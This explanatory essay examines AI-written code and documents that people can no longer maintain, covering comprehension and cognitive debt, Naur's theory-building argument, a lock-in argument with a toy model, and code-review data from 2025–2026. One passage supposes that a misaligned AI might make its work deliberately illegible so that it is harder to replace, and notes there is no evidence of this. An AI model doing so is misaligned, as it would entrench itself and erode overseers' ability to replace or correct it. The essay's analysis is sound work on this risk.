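# AI-generated code and documents that humans can no longer maintain

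## What does it mean that people cannot maintain something an AI built?

People use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write computer programs and to draft engineering designs, contracts and laws. These are all artifacts that somebody has to maintain, which means correcting them, adapting them to new circumstances and extending them once they are in use. AI systems can produce artifacts faster than people can read them, and some may be too large or too unusual for people to repair or change. Anyone who relies on such an artifact also relies on the AI that maintains it, which could make it hard for people to take back the work they delegated.

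Most of the evidence so far concerns software, so a few terms need defining. A codebase is all the files from which a team builds a program. A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits those files, runs commands and tests, and repeats these steps until it finishes a task. A test is a short piece of code that runs part of the program and compares the result with the expected one. In code review, a second developer reads a change before the team adopts it.

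### Maintainable by whom

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish a standard model of software quality, ISO/IEC 25010, now in the second edition that ISO/IEC (2023) issued. In the draft of a companion standard on measurement, ISO/IEC (2026) define maintainability by how effectively and efficiently "the intended maintainers" can modify a product. It has five sub-qualities:

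- modularity: a change to one component has little effect on the others;
- reusability: a part can serve in more than one system, or in building something else;
- analysability: maintainers can assess what an intended change would affect, diagnose the cause of a failure and find the parts they need to modify;
- modifiability: maintainers can change the product without introducing defects or making it worse;
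- testability: somebody can design and run a test that shows whether the product meets a requirement.

The definition depends on who the "intended maintainers" are. One of the draft's measures of modifiability is the share of modifications that maintainers completed on time and without causing an incident. Suppose a coding agent manages this for 95 out of 100 changes to a codebase, and the company's own developers, working without the agent, manage it for 20 out of 100. The codebase scores 0.95 if the agent is the intended maintainer and 0.20 if the developers are. A claim that people cannot maintain an artifact is about the developers' score, and it can be true even if the AI maintains the artifact very well.

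### Four kinds of debt

Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, taught an entrepreneurship course in which student teams built software products over a semester. By week seven or eight, as Storey recounts in *Cognitive Debt* (2026), one team could no longer make even simple changes without breaking something unexpected. The students blamed messy code. When Storey talked it through with them, she found that nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts of the system were supposed to work together.

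Software engineers have four terms for what can go wrong in such a case. The oldest is technical debt, which means shortcuts in the artifact itself that make later changes harder. In *Technical Debt*, a report on a portfolio management program named WyCash, Cunningham (1992) compared shipping first-time code to borrowing. A little debt speeds development if the programmers promptly repay it with a rewrite, but unpaid debt can bring a whole engineering organisation to a standstill. *The Hidden Costs of Coding With Generative AI* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2025) describes the principal as the work of modernising and restructuring the code, and the interest as the added complexity that slows maintenance and raises the risk of failure until somebody does that work.

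Comprehension debt is the gap between what an artifact contains and what the people responsible for it understand. Sanglé-Ferrière (2025), in *The real problem with AI coding*, credits the term to Jason Gorman, founder of the firm Codemanship. Gorman's own account of it, which jduncan (2025), in *Comprehension Debt*, quotes, is that teams produce code faster than they can understand it. Osmani (2026), in *Comprehension Debt*, took the term up and contrasted it with technical debt. Teams usually choose a technical shortcut knowingly and remember roughly where it sits, he argues, whereas comprehension debt builds up over hundreds of reviews in which the code looked fine and the tests passed. (The contrast is one of degree, since programmers also take technical shortcuts without noticing.)

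Cognitive debt, in Storey's sense, is the loss of a team's shared understanding of its system. Storey popularised this use but did not coin the phrase. She described it as already gaining traction, and it appears in a passage on coding with language models that Willison (2025) posted in October. Osmani treats it as a synonym of comprehension debt, while Kosmyna and colleagues applied it to reduced neural engagement in individuals who work with AI assistance. A company that buys a codebase none of its staff has read has a large comprehension debt on the first day, but it has no cognitive debt in Storey's sense because its team has not lost any understanding.

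Intent debt means missing records of why an artifact is the way it is. The three-layer model in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) places technical debt in the code, cognitive debt in people, and intent debt in the specifications and decision records that a team failed to write or keep up to date. The three make one another worse. For example, new team members cannot form an accurate picture of a system whose purpose nobody recorded, and developers with a wrong picture make poor changes, which add technical debt. Storey also notes that a team can clean up code later, but the best time to record the reason for a decision is when the team makes it, and recovering that reason afterwards is sometimes impossible.

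Storey thinks the students had accumulated cognitive and intent debt faster than technical debt. Her account illustrates the distinction better than it shows a cause. It covers one team and relies on the teacher's diagnosis, and the code may well have been messy too. She presents the story as an example of how generative AI affects the pace of development, but gives no figure for how much of the code an AI wrote. AI's role is clearer in *How Generative and Agentic AI Shift Concern from Technical Debt*, where Willison (2026) describes his own projects. He had an AI add entire features without reviewing how it had implemented them. This worked surprisingly well, but he lost his firm picture of what the projects could do and, eventually, his ability to decide with confidence where to take them next. This is one programmer's impression, but experiments have also measured losses of understanding.

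### Naur's argument that documents are not enough

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that writing everything down cannot fully solve this problem. He held that the main product of programming is a "theory" in the programmers' heads, and that the program text and its documentation are secondary. He took the word from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom a person has a theory of an activity if they can carry it out and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

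Naur started from two cases. In one, a group had written a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions for a computer. A second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different machine. They had the annotated program text, extensive written design discussion, and personal advice from the original group. Yet in several major cases they proposed additions that didn't use facilities already built into the compiler and discussed at length in the documentation. These patches would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity. The original programmers spotted the problem instantly and proposed simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without their guidance. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but disorganized additions had made it useless.

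The other case was a system of about 200,000 lines of code for monitoring industrial production. The producer's programmers who diagnosed faults had worked on the system full time for several years, since the design stage, and relied almost entirely on their own knowledge and the annotated program text. The programmers who ran individual installations had documentation and full guidance from the producer, but they still regularly ran into problems because they misunderstood the documentation. The producer's programmers resolved these problems easily.

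According to Naur, a programmer with the theory knows more than the documents contain about how each part of the program corresponds to something in the world, why each part is as it is, and how to fit in a new demand. His argument depends on the last of these, because changing a program well requires seeing how the new demand resembles what the program already does. Naur thought that rules cannot capture this kind of resemblance, any more than they can capture the resemblance between two faces or two tunes, so no document can fully describe it. Many different edits may produce the requested behaviour, but some extend the design naturally while others are patches that will make the next change harder, and only a person with the theory can tell which is which.

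Naur used this idea to explain how programs live and die. A program is alive while a team that has its theory controls the changes to it. It dies when that team dissolves, even if it goes on running and producing useful results, and its death becomes visible only when somebody asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. To revive it, a new team must rebuild the theory. Naur called revival from documents alone "strictly impossible", but a few lines later he described revival as costly and liable to produce a theory that does not match the text. He advised new teams to discard the old text and solve the problem afresh, which he expected to cost no more than revival.

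Naur's evidence supports a weaker claim than "strictly impossible". In two cases, which he knew at first hand or from people who did, good documentation left out things that mattered, and the makers solved in moments problems that readers of the documents could not. The stronger claim, that no document could ever suffice, rests on the argument about resemblance, which is philosophical and open to dispute. The weaker claim still matters for AI-built artifacts, because Naur could assume that whoever wrote a program had built a theory of it along the way. Storey observes that a developer today who writes even messy code comes away with at least a partial picture of it, while a developer who accepts an AI's code may not. In Naur's terms, a program that an agent wrote and nobody studied is already dead when it is delivered, as far as people are concerned.

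It is less clear whether the agent itself has a theory. It can often explain the code and answer questions about it, which was Ryle's test, though Naur held that a theory is inseparable from human beings. In any case, an agent that starts a new session with only the files is in much the same position as a new team with only the documents. Naur's advice to start again now takes less work to follow. Storey suggests that teams could have an agent reimplement a feature to rebuild their own understanding of it, though they would still have to know what the old feature was for.

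### Size, structure and missing reasons

People may be unable to maintain something an AI built because it is too large, because its structure is too unusual, or because nobody recorded the reasons behind it. These obstacles often occur together, but they need different remedies.

Larger systems take longer to understand. A developer who read 200 lines an hour (a rate chosen only for illustration) would need 1,000 hours, or about half a working year, to read Naur's 200,000-line system once. Size alone does not make an artifact impossible to master, since the fault finders in Naur's example did master that system, but they had years to do it and had been there from the start. The task becomes much harder if an agent keeps rewriting the code while people are still reading it.

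Even a tiny artifact can be hard to understand if its structure is unusual. For a positive whole number `n`, the expression `n & (n - 1)` compares the binary digits of `n` and `n - 1`, and the result is zero exactly when `n` is a power of two. (For 8, the digits are 1000 and 0111, which have no 1 in common.) A developer who knows the trick understands it immediately, but one who does not may take a long time to work it out. The same difficulty could arise across a whole codebase if an AI organised it on principles no textbook describes. The design might still be good, and its unusual structure might even make it fast, but people would first have to learn the principles, and it is not obvious who would teach them.

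Missing reasons are the hardest to notice, since they leave no trace in the quality of the code. Consider this piece of a payment program:

```python
from datetime import datetime, timedelta

HOLD = timedelta(hours=26)

def ready_to_pay(approved_at, now):
    """Return True once the company may pay an approved invoice."""
    return now - approved_at >= HOLD

def test_hold():
    approved_at = datetime(2026, 3, 2, 9, 0)
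    assert not ready_to_pay(approved_at, approved_at + timedelta(hours=25))
    assert ready_to_pay(approved_at, approved_at + timedelta(hours=26))
```

The code is short, the names are clear and the test passes, but a maintainer can't tell from any of these why the agent chose a 26-hour wait before payment. If a manager now asks for payment within 12 hours, the maintainer needs that reason to know whether the change is safe. The wait may allow for a list of suspected fraudsters that arrives once a day and takes two hours to load, in which case a shorter wait would let some fraudulent invoices through. A contract with one supplier may have required the delay and since expired. Or the agent may have needed some number and picked 26. The program would be identical in all three cases, and if the maintainer changes the constant and updates the test to match, every check will pass whichever explanation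 is true. The maintainer would know the reason if the agent had recorded it in a one-line comment when it wrote the code.

Not everyone thinks such records are worth the effort. Storey notes that some practitioners care only about what has to change next and expect to reconstruct whatever they need to know. Sometimes they can, because somebody remembers the fraud list or an old email mentions it. But they have to know there is something to look for, and nothing in the code of the payment example suggests that there is.

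### Three kinds of handover

Storey also reports a more radical objection, that people often don't need to understand the system at all, since managers have always had to trust their teams. The analogy is fair as long as the team stays. When an employee leaves, the manager needs somebody who can take over, and on Naur's account a newcomer learns a program's theory by working closely with people who already have it. The equivalent for an AI-built artifact is a handover to people who must maintain it without the AI that built it. How hard this is depends greatly on what help they still have.

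People may have no AI at all, for example because of a long outage, a legal ban, or a general loss of confidence in AI systems. This is the most demanding condition, because people who can maintain an artifact unaided can also maintain it with help.

They may instead have a weaker AI that they trust, such as an older model with a long record of reliable work. It can search and summarise a codebase far faster than a person, but it may not understand what a more capable system built. Its summaries may then unintentionally mislead people.

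People may instead have a strong AI from another developer. This is the natural case when a supplier goes out of business or raises its prices, or when people suspect one particular system. They could then switch suppliers but would still depend on AI as much as before. If they suspect the original system planted something harmful, they also need reason to trust the replacement, which may share some of its flaws.

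A claim that people cannot maintain something is therefore incomplete unless it specifies one of these conditions and a length of time. A codebase of several million lines might be impossible for ten developers to maintain without AI but manageable for the same ten with a strong model from a competitor. Size matters most when people work without AI. An unusual structure may also be too difficult for a weaker AI. If nobody recorded the reason for a decision, that reason is missing under all three conditions, and even the strongest model available can only guess why the invoices have to wait 26 hours.

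## Why would such artifacts make delegation to AI hard to undo?

A company that delegates software work to a coding agent can reverse that decision as long as its own developers can maintain the software without the agent. The worry is that reversing it becomes more expensive the longer the company relies on the agent, until nobody is willing to pay for it. The argument has five steps, and each relies on an assumption that could be false.

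### The argument in five steps

A company might have an agent write and maintain the program that pays its invoices. Unless someone limits its pace, the agent first adds code faster than the company's developers can read it. The company could accept only changes that a developer has understood, but it would then lose much of the speed it was paying for. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how people could lose influence over society without a sudden AI revolt, argues that firms which keep strict human oversight would fall behind firms which don't. It also predicts that AI labour will become too fast, large and complex for close oversight to work.

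Delegation can also create complexity that makes continued delegation necessary. *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (Rosenberg, 1980) cites the mathematician John Kemeny, who praised Dartmouth College's computerised bookkeeping for keeping many thousands of accounts accurately, but acknowledged that it also produced a mass of information so complex that people could no longer cope with it unaided.

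In the second step, the company sends repairs back to the agent. This assumes that the agent is cheaper than a person for each repair, counting the time a person needs to study the code. Suppose a developer needs three days to fix a fault, mostly for reading the code, and the agent needs ten minutes. Each time, it is sensible to give the job to the agent. But the developer's reading would also have made the next repair quicker, and a manager who compares only three days with ten minutes leaves out that benefit.

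If people learn a program mainly by working on it and forget what they don't use, they then stop understanding it. A company could prevent this by reserving some repairs for its developers. But Kulveit and colleagues predict "anticipatory disinvestment". Once firms and workers expect AI to do a task, they have less reason to invest in the human skills for it, even before AI can do the task well. The resulting shortage of skilled people makes the switch to AI more necessary.

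In the fourth step, it becomes more expensive to stop delegating to AI, because the company would have to pay people to study the code as well as maintain it. This matters only if the company can't discard the program. A coding agent may be able to write a replacement cheaply, which weakens this step, though the developers would have to study the replacement before they understood it any better.

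The last step is that no single firm or state will pay to keep withdrawal possible. Like insurance, keeping enough people who understand the program costs money every year and helps only if the agent fails or the company has to stop using it. Part of the benefit goes to others, such as suppliers who would still be paid. A state that required all its firms to keep such people might fear losing business to states that did not. Similarly, Rosenberg wrote that the budgets of projects that produce obscure code leave out the non-monetary drawbacks of relying on it.

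This last assumption looks doubtful for individual firms. Many already pay for backups and second suppliers without any guarantee that their rivals do the same, and customers or regulators can insist on such precautions. The assumption is more plausible for an economy in which most firms use the same few agents. If one firm could manage without those agents, that would not keep the others running, so it has little reason to pay for protecting the wider economy.

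Even if all five steps hold, they show only that going back gets harder. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step in a chain like this does not automatically support the rest. They add that delegation alone does not show that humans have permanently lost influence, because people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. How quickly going back gets harder depends on how fast people learn and forget, and how fast the agent writes.

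### A toy model

A simple model shows how these rates interact. The numbers are invented for illustration. Let U be the number of lines of code that a company's developers understand between them. They learn c new lines a month and lose a fraction d of what they know, because they forget it, because colleagues leave or because the agent rewrites the code. The rate at which their understanding changes is then

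dU/dt = c − dU

where t is time in months. (The d in dU/dt is the usual notation for a rate of change, and the d on the right is the fraction lost.) Understanding stops growing when losses equal learning, which happens at U = c/d. If the developers start from nothing, they understand (c/d)(1 − e^(−dt)) lines after t months.

Suppose that c = 20,000 and d = 0.1, so understanding levels off at 200,000 lines, and that the agent adds 100,000 lines a month to a codebase that starts empty.

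| Time | Lines in the codebase | Lines people understand | Share understood | Monthly loss if people understood everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 1.2 million | 140,000 | 12% | 120,000 lines |
| 2 years | 2.4 million | 182,000 | 8% | 240,000 lines |
| 5 years | 6 million | 200,000 | 3% | 600,000 lines |

The last column roughly indicates how hard it would be to stop using the agent. Suppose the company stopped after one year and froze the code. Its developers would still never understand more than 200,000 lines at once. Even if they understood the whole codebase, they would lose their understanding of 120,000 lines every month, and would need six times their present learning capacity to keep up. If the company stopped after five years, they would need thirty times their present capacity.

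Even developers who never forgot anything would understand only 240,000 lines after twelve months, or 20% of the code. Developers who learned twice as fast but forgot at the original rate would reach 23%, and their share would still fall afterwards. Slowing the agent to 20,000 lines a month, the speed at which people learn, would raise the share to 58% after a year. But it would drop to 17% after five years, because the code would keep growing while people's understanding levelled off. In this model, people can keep up indefinitely only if somebody also limits how much they have to understand.

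One way to do that is to divide the code into modules, so that people who work on one part need to know only the declared interfaces of the others. If every ten lines of code needed one line of interface, the agent would add 10,000 lines of interface a month. The developers could keep up completely for ten months and would still know about 98% of the interfaces after a year. They would know how the parts fit together, but not necessarily how to repair the code inside each part.

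The model also leaves a lot out. It weights every line equally, whereas 12% of a codebase might include nearly everything that matters in an emergency. It also holds c fixed. If the company halved its development staff after the first year, as the third step suggests it might, the ceiling would fall to 100,000 lines and understanding would decline from 140,000 towards it. But c would rise if AI explanations helped people learn faster.

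### From Weizenbaum to gradual disempowerment

The idea is much older than coding agents. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote the early chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s. His paper *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (Weizenbaum, 1972) described large government and military programs as patchworks of techniques with no explicable theory behind them. Teams assembled these programs over many years, and most of the original programmers had moved on by the time anybody used the software. People therefore began to rely on a system at about the time no person or small team could still understand it.

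Weizenbaum concluded that organisations made decisions by rules nobody knew explicitly, and that the system became "immune to change" because any substantial modification by people who did not understand it would probably break it. He thought some compilers and operating systems had already reached this point. Nobody liked certain operating systems, he wrote, but too many people depended on them for anyone to change them much or get rid of them. He feared that such systems would pass from one generation to the next and only grow.

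He credited the mathematician Norbert Wiener with foreseeing this in 1960. Wiener accepted that people might eventually understand any machine they built, but warned that their criticism of it "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant".

Weizenbaum's account contains the third and fourth steps of the argument but lacks the second, because no machine of his time could do the repairs. A system that nobody understood stayed as it was or accumulated additions, and its users discovered the problem when they asked for a change and could not get it. With a coding agent, they may get the change the same afternoon and would then have much less reason to notice that nobody on the staff could have made it.

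In a passage from *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) quoted in Carr's *Eliza's World* (2008), Weizenbaum argued that a computer becomes indispensable once people have built it so deeply into a structure that they can't remove it without fatally damaging the whole. Introducing computers into some human activities may therefore be "an irreversible commitment". His claim is about dependence in general, and a payroll system that every employee understood perfectly could be just as hard to remove as one that nobody understood.

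Kevin Kelly, then editor-at-large of *Wired*, replied to Carr by substituting "printing" for "computer" in Weizenbaum's passage. The passage read just as well, and Kelly concluded that a technology is not worrying merely because it is pervasive, indispensable and irreversible. This is a good answer to the general claim, but not to the narrower one about artifacts that nobody can maintain, because a society that depends on printing still has many people who can read a book, find a mistake and print a corrected edition.

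The ninth chapter of Weizenbaum's book deals with that narrower problem. Its main point, according to a review reposted by the blogger akito-fujita (2023), is that computer programs are hard for people to understand. The reviewer agreed that this was a great shortcoming but held that a program is less dangerous if it can show its reasoning and answer questions about its assumptions and methods. Coding agents can often do this, but their answers may be wrong, and the people who most need the explanations would have the most trouble checking them.

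*The Limits of Computation*, an article about Weizenbaum and ELIZA, quotes his view that even huge systems can be comprehensible if they are models of "very robust theories". His examples in 1972 were Dendral, a program for chemistry, and Mathlab, a program for mathematics. Users who thought Mathlab had given a wrong result could look up the mathematical theory behind it. Unless the program contained an error, they were disagreeing with that theory. The same distinction applies to code written by an agent. People can check a sales tax routine against the tax law, however odd its structure, but if the code delays a payment by 26 hours without explanation, they have nothing to check it against.

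Rosenberg, who wrote her MIT thesis under Weizenbaum, defined incomprehensibility relative to the people who deal with a system, much as ISO and IEC define maintainability. An airline's reservation system might be clear to the clerks who use it every day but baffling to the analysts who try to modify it. Satisfied users are therefore poor evidence that anyone could maintain a system. She also pointed out that people who rely on an incomprehensible system must either do its work themselves or accept its output uncritically. A developer who has to approve thousands of lines of an agent's code in one afternoon is in much the same position.

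Kulveit and colleagues make a broader claim, in which artifacts play only a small part. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well partly because these systems need people's labour and cooperation. Once AI can replace that labour, the pressure to serve people weakens, and those who resist the change lose out to those who accept it. They mention cultural products that people may not fully understand, and parts of culture that people might reach only through AI, much as they now need lawyers to deal with the legal system. But their main argument would hold even if every artifact were easy to read, because a company can replace its developers with an agent that writes excellent, well-documented code. Illegible artifacts add an obstacle for people who have noticed the problem and have the authority to reverse it, since they would first need to find somebody who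 can do the work.

### Illegible by accident or by preference

This can happen even if the AI doesn't want to be indispensable. Rosenberg traced much incomprehensible code to short deadlines, tight budgets, and organisations that rewarded programmers for getting a system to run rather than for making it understandable. An agent trained mainly to pass tests is under similar pressure. It could produce working code that people can't follow simply because nothing in its training penalised that.

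A misaligned AI, meaning one whose aims differ from those its developers intended, might prefer to produce work that people cannot maintain, because that would make the AI harder to replace. No published evidence appears to show that any system has made an artifact illegible for this reason. Sienicki and Sienicki discuss the more general argument that control over resources or decisions could help an AI achieve some other goal, but note that this does not mean every capable AI must seek power or resist intervention. The possibility still matters for a handover, because the finished code might look the same whether or not the AI made it hard to maintain on purpose.

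### Old systems that people wrote themselves

Some governments still pay benefits with programs that people wrote decades ago in COBOL, a programming language from about 1960. Probably no single person can understand the largest of these systems. A sceptic can therefore say that AI adds nothing new, since societies already cope with depending on software that nobody fully understands.

Weizenbaum's essay supports the sceptic's case, because people had built every system he complained about. He also overstated how hard those systems were to replace or change. In the half century since, engineers have replaced many of that period's operating systems and kept extending others.

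The usual reply is that a group of living people understood these systems, even though no single person did. In a benefits office, one programmer may know the payment code, a caseworker may know why some claimants receive two letters, and a lawyer may remember which rule came from a court judgment. The office can bring them together when it needs a change. Every line also had a human author who presumably understood it at least while writing it. In the toy model, U therefore starts close to the size of the whole codebase when people write the system, and then declines. If an agent writes the system, U may never get close to that size, and bringing everyone together does not help with code that nobody ever understood.

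This reply weakens as a system ages. Weizenbaum reported that most of a large system's programmers had left by the time it came into use, and Rosenberg observed that many move to other projects once a system is declared operational. A program whose authors have all died may have no more living experts than one an agent wrote last week.

People can also lose this shared knowledge while building a system. Rosenberg describes how Bank of America computerised its banking in the late 1960s. The designers soon found that no organised set of rules covered everything the staff did. Employees handled many unusual transactions informally, based on each client's situation, and this had worked well enough that the bank had never needed a formal policy. The computer system required fixed rules, so the designers had to create some, and the new system discouraged the personal decisions that staff had made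 before. The system captured only part of what employees knew about exceptional cases, and the bank now made less use of their knowledge.

The reply can also make AI-built artifacts look worse than they are. If caseworkers still decide difficult claims and lawyers still write the rules, they know what the benefits program is supposed to do even if an agent wrote every line. They have lost only the knowledge of how the program does it, and a new team could start from what they still know. The loss is much greater if agents also draft the rules and decide the claims. Then nobody in the office has practised the work the program automates, and new developers would have no one to ask what counts as a correct payment.

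Old systems are therefore good evidence that withdrawal can be slow and expensive, but not that it becomes impossible, since people have replaced them when they had enough time and money. Agents could leave people with less warning. A benefits system written by hand may have taken decades to grow beyond what its maintainers could understand. In the toy model, the codebase takes two months to pass 200,000 lines, the most its developers could ever keep in mind.

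## How much AI-written software do people no longer read?

At some companies, agents already add code faster than people can read it, and developers send the repairs back to the agents. These are the first two steps in the argument for lock-in. Nobody records how much code people read, so it is hard to tell how common they are. Code review records are the closest substitute. At one software company where AI wrote about 90% of proposed changes by April 2026, people did not review roughly a third of all changes and commented on only about a fifth.

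### What the companies' figures measure

Google stated in April 2026 that AI wrote 75% of its new code. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that its coding agent, Claude Code, wrote more than 80% of the code accepted into its shared codebase as of May 2026. OpenAI reports at least 75%, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026).

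All three companies sell coding tools and produced these figures themselves. The figures are also shares of new code, so they don't show how much code there is to read. Suppose two companies each report 80%. At one, people still write 100,000 lines a month and AI adds 400,000. At the other, people have cut back to 20,000 lines and AI writes 80,000. The first company has five times as much new code to read.

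Code can count as AI-written whether or not anyone has read it. A developer may tell an agent exactly what a function should do, then read and correct the result, or may accept a whole feature without opening the files. Using another measure, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026. Leading means that the AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can supervise, correct and approve the work without understanding the output.

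Some people at AI companies say they have largely stopped reading code. Bodkin and colleagues quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also quote a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher, roon, who said that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. The Decoder, in *OpenAI developer predicts programmers will soon "declare bankruptcy"*, reports roon's prediction that many developers will soon openly admit they don't fully understand the code they submit. Roon expects this to cause failures that are harder to debug than usual, but thinks somebody will eventually fix them. These individuals work with the newest models, often on research code, and their remarks may not describe how their colleagues work, let alone programmers at a bank or a hospital.

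### How long the reading would take

Some AI-written changes are too large for anyone to review in the ordinary way. In July 2026 Jarred Sumner used AI to port Bun, a program he created to run JavaScript code outside a web browser. The port covered 535,496 lines and took 11 days. If a careful reader gets through 200 to 400 lines an hour, one person would need about 1,340 to 2,680 hours to read it all, or 8 to 16 months of full-time work. Finishing within the same 11 days would take 15 to 30 people reading eight hours a day.

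This calculation probably overstates how much the maintainers would have to learn, because a port translates an existing program, for example into another programming language, and can keep much of its structure. Maintainers who knew the old version may already know where things are and why they are there, so they could still have much of what Naur calls the program's theory. They could then concentrate on the places where the translation differs from the original. They would not have this prior knowledge of a new program of the same length.

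Lyu and colleagues interviewed 20 people who build coding agents and similar tools. One described an organisation whose AI-generated code had grown from roughly 4 million lines a year to a projected 15 million a month. At the same reading speeds, reading all of it would take between 225 and 450 full-time readers. The interviewee could not say what the additional code was worth to the business.

Another interviewee gave a more ordinary example. A week's commits, which are saved sets of changes, used to contain a few hundred lines and take an hour or two to read. Now they might contain 10,000 or 20,000 lines, which would take 25 to 100 hours. The interviewee said people "have started to give up" on reading them.

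### Review at a company that doubled its output

The best evidence on how AI affects code review comes from one mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by the number of pull requests each engineer merged per month. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that colleagues can review before the team merges it.

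*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests and the work of 802 developers at one company between January 2024 and April 2026. The share of pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored rose from almost zero to about 90% over that period.

| Measure | Earlier | By April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
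| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

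The percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests at this company also grew a lot. If 89% of pull requests received human review in early 2025, the number that received none grew about ninefold by April 2026, while the number with a human comment rose by about two thirds.

Reviewers do not seem to have checked AI-written code less carefully than other code. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those with the AI label were about as likely as the others to receive a human review, drew about 9% more comments, and took about 20% longer to get from the first review to a merge. The more likely explanation is that the number of changes grew, leaving reviewers less time for each one, whoever wrote it. Late in the period, the company also began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

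People could have read this code. If every pull request had been of median size, a developer's monthly output would have been about 740 lines in early 2025 and 2,700 in April 2026. At 200 to 400 lines an hour, a colleague could have read the 2025 output in 2 to 4 hours and the 2026 output in 7 to 14. The true figures are higher, since a few very large pull requests would raise the average above the median. This reading would add a lot to a working month, but would take far less time than reading the Bun port. The company could still have had people review everything if it had accepted a smaller increase in output, a choice that Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to discourage.

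He and colleagues are more confident that AI raised developers' output than they are about the size of the increase. Developers chose when to start using AI and how heavily, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after a change in AI use with that of colleagues whose use did not change in the same months. Their preferred estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by a factor of 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026. Estimates of the average effect of adopting AI ranged from about 14% to 42%, depending on the statistical method. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools and had many new codebases, so the researchers treat their results as an upper bound for the industry.

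The review figures have a different weakness, because review records don't show whether anyone read the code. A colleague who approves a change without comment may have studied it for an hour or only glanced at the title. The developer who directed the AI may also have read the code before proposing it. The data show only that, by April 2026, about a third of changes had no recorded sign that a second person had examined them, or about four fifths if silent approvals don't count as examination. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but, as He and colleagues note, such measures miss slower damage to maintainability.

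Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *On Autopilot?* (2026) compared pull requests (proposed code changes) that people wrote alone, that AI wrote alone, and that people wrote with AI. Most of those written with AI closed without any explicit review. Contributors who did not own the code they were changing submitted 67.5% of the AI-assisted pull requests, and projects approved these faster and with less scrutiny than AI-assisted changes from core members. The reverse was true for changes that people wrote alone. Outsiders probably know the code least, so their changes most need a second reader. But a maintainer can read a change and merge it without leaving a review, and a small project may have nobody else to ask.

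Bodkin and colleagues studied leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026. They found that output had risen and that human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line of code, and far fewer still on code from automated accounts. Because the number of lines rose, comments per line would have fallen even if reviewers had written as many comments as before. The measure is therefore a reasonable guide to how much attention each line gets, but a poor guide to how hard reviewers work.

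### What developers describe

Two 2026 studies examined what developers do when they meet code they don't understand, either by asking developers or by collecting what they had written. Pull request records can't show this.

Lyu and colleagues interviewed 20 people from 12 organisations between February and May 2026, and then surveyed 80 others who had built such agents. Eighteen of the interviewees used coding agents in their own daily work, and 16 said they now implemented things faster. One had submitted perhaps more than 100,000 lines of code in six months without personally writing any. Several described putting off understanding the code. One explained that you keep moving if the code runs, but have no idea where to begin when you later want to restructure it. Another knew there was a "landmine" in the AI-generated code but carried on because of pressure to deliver.

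This differs a little from Osmani's account, in which comprehension debt builds up unnoticed while the tests pass, because these developers knew what they were leaving for later.

One interviewee also described the second step of the argument almost exactly. When a bug appears in code that people cannot understand, the team asks the AI to analyse and fix it, then runs tests to check that existing features still work. Lyu and colleagues comment that this works around the team's lack of understanding without correcting it, and makes the team more dependent on AI. In the survey, 53.9% of respondents rated the practice effective, the lowest share for any of the twelve practices they considered, so developers may use it without much confidence in it.

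Some people don't think unread code is a problem. One interviewee recalled that programmers at first distrusted compilers and wanted to check the machine code they produced, but that most people later stopped writing machine code. The interviewee expected the same to happen with AI. Whether the comparison holds depends on how far tests and other checks can replace understanding the code.

In *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 sources published between February 2025 and September 2026, mostly articles by practitioners. They use "cognitive debt" more broadly than Storey does, to mean the gap between what a person or team understands and what their work requires them to understand. The articles describe developers who approve changes they haven't fully read, and reviewers who confirm that the tests pass but examine the logic less closely.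 Some developers paste an error message into a chat without first considering what might have caused it. One source claimed that a problem that someone who understood the system could fix in ten minutes could take four hours to investigate when nobody did.

These two studies show that the behaviour exists and how it comes about, but not how common it is. All 20 people Lyu and colleagues interviewed build agents professionally, and 15 work at large technology companies. Tavantzis and colleagues searched for articles about a loss of understanding, so they found people worried about it, and they deliberately report no frequencies. The articles are also not fully independent of one another. Their number peaked in March 2026, the month after Storey, a co-author of the review, published her post on cognitive debt.

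### Who changes the code afterwards

*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) found that, in a large sample of open-source projects, people made 1,816 of the 2,070 commits that modified agent-written code, or 87.7%. This suggests that developers on those projects had not generally handed maintenance to agents.

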